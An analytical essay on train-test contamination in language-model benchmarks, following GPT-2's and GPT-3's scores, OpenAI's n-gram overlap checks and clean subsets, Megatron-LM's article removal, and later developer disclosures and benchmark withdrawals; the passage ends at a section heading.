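Radford and colleagues trained four models, and gave the name GPT-2 to the largest. Here are their zero-shot scores:

| Benchmark and score | Previous record | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.23% | 45.99% | 55.48% | 60.12% | 63.24% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 85.7% | 87.65% | 92.35% | 93.45% | 93.30% |
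| Children's Book Test, named entities | 82.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.05% |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| enwik8, bits per byte | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| text8, bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
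| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

The column headings give the number of parameters in millions, but they are best read as names because the original parameter counts were wrong, according to the notes to the code release, *gpt-2*. Enwik8 and text8 are samples of Wikipedia, the first with the pages' formatting code and the second without it.

Larger models did better on almost every benchmark. GPT-2 had less of an advantage over earlier models on benchmarks that supplied more training text. On WikiText-2, which has 2 million training words, it cut the record perplexity by more than half. WikiText-103 uses the same test articles but has 103 million training words, and GPT-2 improved on that record by only 4 percent. On One Billion Word, which has about 800 million training words, it did far worse than the record holder. Much of its gain on the small benchmarks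 therefore probably came from training on more text rather than from a better design.

GPT-2's results on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 are hard to reconcile. The test articles are the same, except that WikiText-2 replaces more of the rare words with the unknown-word symbol. Yet the smallest model did much better on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 29.41 against 37.50, while the largest did slightly worse on it. Going from 762 million to 1,542 million parameters lowered perplexity by 8 percent on WikiText-2 and 21 percent on WikiText-103. The symbol accounts for only about 2 percent more of the words in WikiText-2, which seems too few to explain these differences. OpenAI may have scored the two benchmarks, or the different models, in slightly different ways. If so, GPT-2's 4 percent lead on WikiText-103 is not very secure.

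OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), compared GPT-2's record scores with estimates of human performance. For the Children's Book Test, the human estimates were 96 percent on common nouns and 92 percent on names, but these were Bajgar and coauthors' estimates for people and models combined. People alone had scored 81.6 percent on both in the original study, though on the test books rather than the validation books that OpenAI used. GPT-2 may therefore already have been better than typical readers at this test, even though the announcement's table shows it scoring below the human estimates.

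For LAMBADA, the GPT-2 announcement gave human accuracy as over 95 percent and human perplexity as "~1–2". *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) suggests the perplexity figure was an educated guess based on how the benchmark was built. The human accuracy figure is well above the 86 percent that one reader scored in a study by Chu and colleagues.

### The failure on One Billion Word

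GPT-2's perplexity on One Billion Word was 42.16, nearly twice the record of 21.8. This means its loss was almost one bit per word higher. The announcement listed only the results that set records, so it omitted this one.

Radford and colleagues offered two likely reasons. One Billion Word has the largest training set of the eight datasets, so models trained on it had the most to learn from. Its preprocessing, which shuffles the sentences, is also among the most destructive.

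Both reasons are plausible, though shuffling removes the context for every model. The models trained on the benchmark had at least been trained on isolated sentences. Their training data also included other sentences from the same articles as the test sentences, and the overlap figures below suggest that this advantage over GPT-2 could have been considerable. A bigger model might not have closed the gap either, since the last doubling in size lowered perplexity by only 5 percent, compared with 11 percent on the Penn Treebank.

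### Turning benchmark text back into prose

The text of these benchmarks is formatted differently from web pages. In WikiText-103, "side-by-side" appears as "side @-@ by @-@ side" and "4.2" as "4 @.@ 2", and punctuation marks have spaces around them. A model trained on WikiText-103 learns these conventions from its first few articles. GPT-2 had rarely encountered them in training, so it would have given too much probability to ordinary spelling.

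OpenAI therefore wrote detokenizers, short programs that convert each benchmark back into something like normal prose. The programs are reversible, so one can restore the benchmark's exact text from the converted version. If a benchmark sometimes wrote "side-by-side" as one word and sometimes with the symbols, a program that wasn't reversible could turn both into the same text, and the model would never have to predict which one the benchmark used. A reversible program preserves such differences, so the probability of the converted text can stand in for the probability of the original.

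The total loss then has to be divided by the original number of words. *Megatron-LM*, which used the same approach, reports that the WikiText-103 test set has 245,566 words in its original form and 270,329 tokens after conversion. If GPT-2's token count was the same, its perplexity of 17.48 per word corresponds to about 13.5 per token.

Detokenizers lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5. GPT-2 would have set records on WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank without them. But on WikiText-103 it beat the previous best by only 0.82, which is less than the detokenizers' gain. Without them, its perplexity there would have been about 20 or higher, and it would not have set a record.

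The adjustment seems fair, because a detokenizer contains no information about the articles and few people care how well a model predicts "@-@". Still, Radford and colleagues describe it as a simple form of domain adaptation. GPT-2 had no training on the benchmarks, but programmers who knew each benchmark's format had adapted the text to suit the model.

The Penn Treebank replaces nearly one word in 20 with an unknown-word symbol, and no program can recover the original words. The symbol occurs only 26 times in WebText, so GPT-2 must have given the first one in each passage a very low probability, although it could then copy the symbol from the earlier text. This may be why the smallest model did worse than the previous record on the Penn Treebank, despite being trained on thousands of times more text.

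### Telling the model where the sentence ends

On LAMBADA, GPT-2 at first got 52.66 percent of the missing words right. The best earlier score by an ordinary language model, one that chose from its full vocabulary, was 19 percent. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it.

Suppose the last sentence is "She turned round and looked at ___" and the answer is "Gabriel". GPT-2 might give "Gabriel" a probability of 0.12 and "the" a probability of 0.30, since the sentence could continue with "the door" or "the others".

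Radford and colleagues added a stop-word filter, which prevents the model from answering with very common words such as "the". With the filter, "Gabriel" would rank first in the example. Accuracy rose to 63.24 percent, or about 545 more correct answers if the score covers all 5,153 test passages.

GPT-2 needed the filter to beat the earlier accuracy record of 59.23 percent, but not to reach its perplexity of 8.63. The filter makes the comparison with human readers fairer, because they knew from the start that only one word was missing. But it also relies on the testers' knowledge that LAMBADA's answers are seldom common words. The model that held the earlier record could choose only words from the passage. The same restriction would have lowered GPT-2's score, because 19 percent of the answers don't appear there.

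In 2020, OpenAI solved the problem differently in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, by first showing the model several completed fill-in-the-blank examples. From these, the model could infer that the answer was exactly one word. This raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points, to 86.4 percent, but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 percent.

Something besides the filter must also have differed in the scoring when david5819 tried to reproduce the results for the smallest GPT-2. In addition to the lower accuracy, that run gave a perplexity of 40.1, compared with OpenAI's 35.13. The difference is more than three times the standard error, and the filter can't explain it because filtering the model's answers doesn't change the probability of the correct word.

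OpenAI's edition of LAMBADA has stayed in use longer than its filter. *Voltic* (2026), a paper on memory in recurrent models, uses that edition and also measures perplexity per word on WikiText-103.

### Searching 8 million documents for test text

To look for copied text, Radford and colleagues counted 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive words. They first put the text in lower case and kept only letters and numbers, with a single space between words. A sentence in WikiText-103 begins "The race was first held in 1829, and since 1845 has taken place". These 13 words contain six overlapping 8-grams. The first is "the race was first held in 1829 and", and the second runs from "race" to "since".

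WebText contains billions of 8-grams, and a complete list would take up over 300 gigabytes, so the researchers stored them in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a phrase, a program applies several formulas, each of which turns the phrase into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. If a phrase's positions are 12, 407 and 9,311, the program looks it up later by checking those three bits. If any of them is 0, the phrase is not in the filter. If all three are 1, the phrase is probably there, but other phrases could have set those bits.

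A Bloom filter therefore never misses an exact match, but it occasionally reports a false one. OpenAI built its filters to do this at most once in 100 million lookups. At that rate, a filter needs about 38 bits per phrase, or less than 40 gigabytes for all of WebText.

The researchers checked the filter by looking up a million generated strings, and it matched none of them. This test is too small to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100 million, because a filter with ten times that rate would most likely have matched none either. But even at the higher rate, the filter would probably produce no false matches on WikiText-103's test set, which has only about 245,000 8-grams.

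The last step was to look up every 8-gram in a test set and calculate the percentage that the filter found. Radford and colleagues did the same with each benchmark's own training set:

| Test set | Found in its own training set | Found in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
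| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| Average | 5.9% | 3.2% |

### Benchmarks that overlap with themselves

The high figures in the first column surprised the researchers. The WikiText-103 test article that is also in the training set accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of the 9.09 percent, if it is of average length. Much of the rest comes from paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors reuse in articles on related subjects, such as battles of the Korean War.

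*How much do language models copy from their training data?* gives more examples from WikiText-103. The training set has 159 articles about the Boat Race, the annual rowing race between Oxford and Cambridge, and one 100-word passage occurs 56 times in the training set. Another passage of at least 100 words, about the film *The Hustler*, is in both the training and test sets.

WikiText-2 has the same test articles as WikiText-103, but only 0.66 percent of their 8-grams are in its much smaller training set. A search will find more matches in a larger training set, even if nobody has copied the test.

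Radford and colleagues used the table to argue that most benchmarks, except WikiText-2 and text8, don't overlap with WebText significantly more than with their own training sets. This is a fairly strong defense of GPT-2's records. The model that GPT-2 overtook on WikiText-103 had trained on text containing 9.09 percent of the test 8-grams, compared with 2.42 percent for GPT-2, and had probably read that text many more times. But overlap can help both models, so the comparison is of little use in judging whether either score is too good.

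*Megatron-LM* later used the same reasoning less carefully. It reported that its training data contained 10.8 percent of the 8-grams in WikiText-103's test set. Because it considered this consistent with the earlier figure of 9.09 percent, it was confident that no test documents had been included by accident. But the 9.09 percent overlap includes a complete test article, so a similar figure can't rule out a complete test article in Megatron-LM's training data.

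A better baseline is the overlap within WebText. OpenAI held back some WebText documents for testing, and in the median one, 2.6 percent of the 8-grams also occurred in the training documents. The benchmarks' average overlap of 3.2 percent is therefore close to what one would expect from any web page.

### What the matches did to the scores

For some benchmarks, the researchers went further and looked at the matching passages or compared scores.

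OpenAI found that WebText contained *The Jungle Book*, one of the test books in the Children's Book Test, so it used the validation books, which had no significant overlap with WebText. The previous records in OpenAI's table are higher than the test scores that Bajgar and coauthors reported for their best models, so they are presumably validation scores too, which would make the comparison fair.

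The Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to, and the check found matches for only ten of them. Two were false positives, and only one of the other eight appeared in text that gave away the answer. Counting matches can therefore overstate contamination, so a person has to read them to see which ones reveal answers.

CoQA is a set of conversations about short documents. About 15 percent of its news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those, on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that overlap raised the score across all of CoQA by 0.5 to 1 point. WebText could not have contained the questions or answers, because CoQA came out after OpenAI stopped collecting links. Training on a document therefore seems to help a little even without any questions about it.

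LAMBADA provides the most direct test of whether copied text affected GPT-2's scores. On average, 1.2 percent of a passage's 8-grams also appeared in WebText. GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 lower on passages with more than 15 percent overlap. When the researchers removed every passage with any overlap, perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. They attributed the small change to the fact that only 1 passage in 200 had significant overlap.

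This explanation holds up, because an overlap of one in 200 passages, or about 26, couldn't have made a large difference. Even if GPT-2 had memorized all 26 and given each answer a probability of 1, an overall perplexity of 8.63 would mean 8.72 on the rest, and accuracy on the rest would be about 63.0 percent.

The clean subset is slightly biased, however. A typical passage has around sixty 8-grams, and one common phrase is enough to get it removed. Passages with common phrases are probably easier than average. Removing them could explain some or even all of the small drop in accuracy, in which case the effect of memorization was even smaller.

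### How much could overlap lower perplexity?

Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gives "a small but consistent benefit to reported results". They recalculated the scores for LAMBADA, but for the six benchmarks in the table they gave only the amount of overlap. To work out the largest plausible effect, one can again assume that memorized tokens cost nothing. If the perplexity on all other text is P and the memorized share is s, then:

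reported perplexity = P^(1 − s)

With an average loss of 3.0 nats on the other text, the results are:

| Share of tokens that cost nothing | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 1% | 2.97 | 19.5 |
| 2.42% | 2.93 | 18.7 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 14.9 |

When a model has memorized a small share of the test tokens, its perplexity falls by about 3 percent for every 1 percent of tokens memorized, because each of those tokens would otherwise have had a loss of 3 nats. Memorizing the same amount of text lowers perplexity more for a model with a higher loss.

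The percentage of matching 8-grams is a reasonable guide to s. Each match marks a place where the training data contains the same seven words followed by the same eighth word, so the model could in principle recall the eighth. The first seven words of a copied passage don't count, which makes sense because a model needs a few words to identify the passage.

GPT-2's record on WikiText-103 may depend on this overlap. If the model predicted 2.42 percent of the words with certainty, an overall perplexity of 17.48 means 18.8 on the rest, which is worse than the previous record of 18.3. The same calculation for enwik8 moves GPT-2 from 0.93 bits per byte to 0.99, level with the previous record. The effect on perplexity is therefore small, at most 7 percent for WikiText-103, but it could be enough to change which model holds a record.

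This assumption is deliberately extreme, and under it overlap helps the older model more than GPT-2. If the older model predicted the overlapping 9.09 percent of its test words perfectly, its perplexity on the remaining words would be 24.5, compared with 18.3 overall. Overlap is therefore unlikely to be the reason GPT-2 scored better.

GPT-2 also doesn't seem to have memorized much of WebText. Its perplexity was similar on the documents it was trained on and on those OpenAI held back, and both perplexities fell as the models got larger. If it had memorized much of its training text, it would have done much better on the training documents.

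That average could still include individual passages that GPT-2 had memorized. The Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in WebText, and GPT-2 can reproduce the rest of it when given the first sentence and a half. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* reports several cases where GPT-2 reproduced over 1,000 words from its training data. The passages that models copied at such length tended to occur many times in the training data. The effect of overlap therefore depends partly on how often a test passage occurs there. OpenAI's filters couldn't measure this, because a Bloom filter is the same whether a phrase has been added once or 40 times.

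### What 8-grams miss and what they flag wrongly

An 8-gram matches only if all eight words are the same and in the same order. Changing one word in a copied text therefore eliminates eight matches, and changing every eighth word eliminates them all. If an American website copies a British article but changes "honour" to "honor", every 8-gram containing that word stops matching. A paraphrase, translation or detailed plot summary may have no matches, though any of them could help a model guess a missing name.

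The overlap table contains an example of this weakness. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, but the filter found 1.63 percent of the 8-grams from WikiText-2 in WebText and 2.42 percent of those from WikiText-103. The most likely reason is that the unknown-word symbol replaces more words in WikiText-2, and no web page has the symbol in those places.

Radford and colleagues suggested that fuzzy matching, which also finds similar texts, might work better. Lee and colleagues later developed tools that find both near-copies and long exact repeats. They found that train-test overlap affected over 4 percent of the validation sets of standard datasets.

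Exact matching also produces false alarms. "In the second half of the nineteenth century" has eight words, and a model can complete it without having seen the test article. Radford and colleagues inspected the matches and found many common phrases like this, along with longer matches from duplicated text. Matching longer runs of words reduces false alarms, and OpenAI moved to 13-grams for GPT-3, but longer runs are also more likely to miss copied text in which a single word has changed.

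In the sample of 20-word runs, 1.2 percent turned up in WebText. These were almost certainly copies, since hardly any stock phrase is that long. If the test articles contain copied text at the same rate, about half of the 2.42 percent of matching 8-grams came from copied passages and the rest from ordinary phrases. If GPT-2 predicted the copied 1.2 percent of words perfectly, its perplexity on the rest of WikiText-103 would be 18.1, just below the old record of 18.3. But the estimate of 1.2 percent is based on only 12 matches, so the true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

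## GPT-3 in 2020: benchmarks withdrawn because the model had seen them

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI left out six of the benchmarks it had used for GPT-2, because most or all of their text was in GPT-3's training data. It kept the Penn Treebank and LAMBADA, even though 43 percent of LAMBADA's test passages had matches in the training data.

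### Wikipedia and books in the training data

OpenAI had kept Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data and had rejected Common Crawl because too much of it was unintelligible. For GPT-3 it used both. A classifier picked out Common Crawl pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia or books, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the final mixture:

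| Source | Times read | Share of training | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and drew more heavily on the sources it considered higher quality. Training therefore covered less than half of the Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia more than three times. The articles in WikiText-103's test set were among the most repeated text in the training data.

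### Six benchmarks left out and one kept

These were OpenAI's decisions on GPT-2's old benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported for GPT-3 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, WikiText-103, enwik8, text8 | No | Almost entirely in the training data |
| Children's Book Test | No | Almost entirely in the training data |
| One Billion Word | No | A high fraction in the training data |
| Penn Treebank | Yes | Older than the modern internet |
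| LAMBADA | Yes | Many matches, but little effect on the score |

Overlap with the training data could have lowered GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 7 percent at most. No useful limit can be set for a model that has read the whole test set, because perfect recall would give a perplexity of 1. The benchmarks withdrawn for GPT-3 also had too little unseen text left to test separately.

One reason to trust the Penn Treebank is that few websites are likely to have copied its text, which consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the late 1980s. Its age alone is a poor reason, because the stories in the Children's Book Test are much older, and Project Gutenberg can give them away online because they are so old. The 2019 check found only 0.88 percent of the Penn Treebank's 8-grams in WebText, but GPT-3's training data was far larger, and OpenAI's table of overlap figures doesn't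 include the Penn Treebank.

GPT-3's zero-shot perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 20.50, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2, a large improvement of 0.8 bits per word. But OpenAI's main perplexity score for its largest model now came from the benchmark whose artificial text had led Merity and colleagues to build WikiText.

### The filter and its bug

OpenAI had tried to prevent all this. Before training, a program searched the training data for 13-grams that also occurred in the development or test set of any benchmark in the study. It ignored capital letters and punctuation. Whenever it found a match, it was supposed to do the following:

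1. Cut out the 13 words and a 200-character window around them.
2. Throw away any leftover piece shorter than 200 characters.
3. Delete the whole document if the cuts had split it into more than ten pieces.

An earlier version of the filter deleted a whole document after a single match, which removed too many books. If a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of a novel, the filter would delete the entire novel.

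A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI discovered this only when it analysed the remaining overlap, and by then retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI blamed the bug for the nearly complete overlap with the Wikipedia benchmarks and the Children's Book Test.

The filter also deliberately ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. But this rule also exempted test passages that dozens of websites had copied, and a model is especially likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training data. A passage like the one about the Boat Race, with its 56 copies, could have got through even if the filter had worked as intended.

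### Comparing clean and full scores

OpenAI made a clean subset of each benchmark it kept by removing every example that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 words) with the training data. For benchmarks with short examples, it used shorter runs, usually of at least eight words. It then compared the model's scores on the clean subset and the full benchmark. A lower score on the clean subset would suggest that memorization had inflated the full benchmark score.

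Under the rule, one match was enough to remove even a long passage, and the search covered the whole collection, including the Common Crawl pages that were not used to train GPT-3. A quarter of the benchmarks had matches for over half of their examples.

For accuracy, and for any other score averaged over examples, the comparison follows a simple formula:

full score − clean score = share flagged × (flagged score − clean score)

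The flagged score is the score on the examples with matches. These are some of OpenAI's results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Share flagged | Flagged score | Clean score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank | 43% | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| LAMBADA, without blanks | 43% | 78.5 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| PIQA | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag | 1.5% | 86.2 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
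| DROP | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| QuAC | 99.5% | 44.3 | 54.1 | 44.3 |

GPT-3 scored seven points higher on the flagged examples in HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions. Only 152 of the 10,042 examples were flagged, so removing them changed the overall score by just 0.1 points. The overlap therefore barely affected the HellaSwag score, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 gained nothing from text it had seen.

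DROP and QuAC consist of questions about passages of text. OpenAI inspected the matches and found the passages in the training data, but never the questions with their answers. The clean score was seven points lower than the full score on DROP and ten points higher on QuAC. Neither difference is much evidence about memorization, because QuAC's clean subset had only 38 examples and DROP's 638 were probably not typical of the rest.

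PIQA, a set of practical questions about everyday objects, is harder to judge. GPT-3 did over ten points better on the flagged questions than on the clean ones, and the question writers had based some of the flagged questions on web pages in the training data. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar gap. OpenAI therefore suspected that the copied questions were easier. It couldn't prove this, so it marked the PIQA score with an asterisk.

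It did the same for the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test with 273 questions. The 2019 check had found matches for only ten of them in WebText, but GPT-3's training data contained 132.

### GPT-3 on LAMBADA

Before GPT-3, the best accuracy on LAMBADA was 68.0 percent, by Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model with 17 billion parameters. The best perplexity was GPT-2's 8.63. GPT-3 beat both in every setting:

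| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| One | 72.5% | 3.35 |
| Several (few-shot) | 86.4% | 1.92 |

In the zero-shot test, the model continued the passage. The other two tests used the fill-in-the-blank prompt. One of OpenAI's sample lines reads "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer, "Bob". The test passage comes last in the same form, and the model has to supply the word after the arrow. OpenAI took the worked examples from LAMBADA's development set.

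A single example always gave worse results than none, perhaps because a model needs several to recognize the pattern. With several examples, even a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG. The largest model scored 86.4 percent, about the same as the 86 percent scored by the one person Chu and colleagues tested.

OpenAI flagged 2,209 of LAMBADA's 5,153 test passages for possible overlap with the training data, and judged that much of the overlap was genuine. GPT-3's accuracy on the other 2,944 was 86.0 percent, 0.4 points below its score on the full test set.

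The flagged and clean passages differed by 0.9 points, which is about one standard error, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to +3 points. If the two groups are equally hard, even a three-point difference would have raised the full score by only about 1.3 points, compared with GPT-3's 18-point lead over Turing-NLG.

The prompt also makes a memorized passage harder to use, because a blank and an arrow come before the answer, where a model could normally continue the text word for word. Without blanks, the difference between flagged and clean passages was 1.3 points, which is slightly larger than with blanks but could still be due to chance. These figures are evidence against the later suggestion by T0's developers that GPT-3's LAMBADA score owed much to training on the test set.

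### What an equal score can hide

All of this assumes that the flagged passages are about as hard as the clean ones. Suppose they are harder, and a model that had never read them would get 77 percent of them right, compared with 86 percent of the clean ones. If memorization added ten points, GPT-3 would score 87 percent on the flagged passages and 86 percent on the clean ones, which is almost exactly what it did score. Its full score would then be about four points too high.

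OpenAI acknowledged that memorization might inflate a result and be "precisely counteracted by some statistical bias causing the clean subset to be easier". It thought this unlikely because many benchmarks showed almost no difference between scores on the clean subset and on the full benchmark, and because the differences were much the same for small models, which are unlikely to memorize.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because in 16 of the 42 comparisons in its table, OpenAI flagged fewer than a tenth of the examples. The two scores could hardly have differed in those cases, no matter what the model had memorized. In StoryCloze, OpenAI flagged only two of 1,871 examples.

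The small models are better evidence, because if the flagged LAMBADA passages were harder, a small model that hadn't memorized them should do worse on them than on the clean ones. But OpenAI reports the small-model result in half a sentence, without figures for LAMBADA, and passages that are equally hard for a small model may not be equally hard for a large one. Testing both groups of passages on a large model that had not trained on the novels would be more convincing.

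OpenAI also found that GPT-3's loss was only slightly higher on held-out text than on its training text, and that this gap barely grew with model size, which suggests little memorization overall. But most of the training text was Common Crawl, which the model was trained on at most once, so the average gap is weak evidence about Wikipedia articles that it was trained on three times or more.

I think overlap probably added at most a point or two to GPT-3's LAMBADA score. Experiments that deliberately add test text to the training data can measure the effect more directly.

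### Removing the test articles first

*Megatron-LM*, a 2019 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, had also used Wikipedia as training data, but took the simpler approach of first removing the articles in WikiText-103's test set. It left out BookCorpus too, so it could report scores on both WikiText-103 and LAMBADA.

Removing whole articles from the training data works only if the testers know where the test text came from. It would not work for One Billion Word, whose test sentences come from thousands of unidentified news reports. It also misses copies on other websites. Megatron-LM's training data included news and general web pages, and after the removal it still contained up to 10.8 percent of the test set's 8-grams. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, but only by comparing training documents with one another.

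The remaining overlap could have mattered, because the models went through their training data more than four times. But even on the extreme assumption that the largest model predicted 10.8 percent of the test words perfectly, its overall perplexity of 10.81 would mean 14.4 on the rest. That is still better than the previous record of 15.79, so the new record looks secure.

The score may not qualify as "zero-shot", because the researchers removed only the test articles. The model presumably trained on most of the benchmark's 28,475 training articles, in their ordinary Wikipedia form. GPT-2 scored 17.48 without that training.

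Megatron-LM's approach gave usable scores on two benchmarks, while OpenAI tried to keep dozens out of GPT-3's training data and withdrew six. OpenAI's filter searched every source for copied text, so it would have been more thorough than Megatron-LM's approach if it had worked.

### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI published the share of flagged examples and the clean score for almost every benchmark it reported for GPT-3. Few developers have done as much since. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined the main models of 30 developers and found that only nine developers gave outsiders enough information to judge the overlap. Four of the nine had open training data, which anyone could search. The other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data.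 Among the rest, Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who report a score on a public test should also release the training data or publish overlap figures, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. As a warning, they cite GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. OpenAI had reported no contamination, but GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

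Under their proposal, each developer would choose its own method, so the figures would not be comparable. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 compared runs of characters, for example, while most others compare runs of tokens. The researchers had also asked developers to adopt a common procedure with shared scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the idea didn't spread.

An overlap figure alone can also mislead. DROP's was 93 percent, but the matching documents contained no answers. I think developers should also publish the clean score and describe the matches, as OpenAI did in 2020.

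Disclosure has not improved since Zhang and colleagues' survey. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed 13 companies and concluded that none adequately disclosed overlap between its training data and its tests. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had all passed the earlier survey. Different criteria may explain some of this change, since Zhang and colleagues had set only a minimum standard.

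Developers now tend to describe particular cases instead. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives an example from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model had to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. Its working led to 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it then wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization and found that reworded questions, official solutions and other models' answers had stayed in the training data despite its efforts to remove them. An exact 13-gram search would probably miss many of the reworded questions.

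Anthropic recommended canary strings, unique codes that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. But *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can both reproduce the code from BIG-bench, an older collection of tests. Google confirmed that it filters out benchmarks in other ways. Reproducing the code doesn't prove that a model has seen the test questions, because blog posts about AI testing also quote it.

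In February 2026, OpenAI again withdrew a benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, a separate model checked the conversations for leaks.

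This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't say how many. It also didn't report results from searching its own training data, which would have been a more direct test for GPT-5.2. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it left out MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination. For SWE-bench, it used a variation on the clean subset. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same website, explains that a Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that it came from memory. Anthropic then removed suspicious solutions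 at different thresholds, and Mythos Preview's results remained strong at all of them. This method can detect memorization without searching the training data, but it depends on how well the Claude model can tell a remembered fix from one that any good programmer would write.

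## Experiments on how much overlap raises a score

With a finished model, researchers can only compare its scores on test passages that were in the training data with its scores on the rest, and one group may be easier than the other. Experiments avoid this problem by training models on versions of the data with and without the test passages.

### Near-duplicates and deduplicated training data

Lee and colleagues did both kinds of study. They searched for near-duplicates, pairs of texts with almost the same wording. Two sentences in One Billion Word, for example, differ only in whether a comma follows "I left for California in 1979". The benchmark's creators had removed exact duplicates, but 4.9 percent of the validation sentences still had a near-duplicate in the training set.

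These are the perplexities of three existing models. RealNews is a collection of online news articles, and GROVER is a model trained on it:

| Model and test | All text | Near-duplicates | Unique text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, One Billion Word | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base, RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's perplexity is 8 percent higher on the unique sentences than on the whole set. That is more than its 5 percent lead over Baevski and Auli's model, though their model had the same training sentences and presumably benefited from the overlap too. The 8 percent difference is only a correlation, because many near-duplicates are news agency reports that several newspapers printed, and such reports may be easy to predict anyway.

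Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. They used the original collection for the first model, removed near-duplicate documents for the second, and removed repeated runs of 50 or more tokens for the third. If a text occurred in both the training and validation sets, they deleted the training copy.

All three models did about equally well on validation passages without near-duplicates, but on passages with near-duplicates, the model trained on the original collection had a clearly lower perplexity than the other two. The models were tested on the same passages, so differences in passage difficulty can't explain the gap. Smaller models, trained three times on each version of the data, showed the same pattern.

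The extra copies didn't make the model better at predicting other text. Removing repeated runs of text from the training data lowered the large model's perplexity on a separate collection of Wikipedia articles by almost 3. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times in C4's training set, and a model can't learn much from the last 61,000 copies. The same sentence occurs 61 times in the validation set, where a model that has memorized it gets a better score.

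### Adding test questions to the training data

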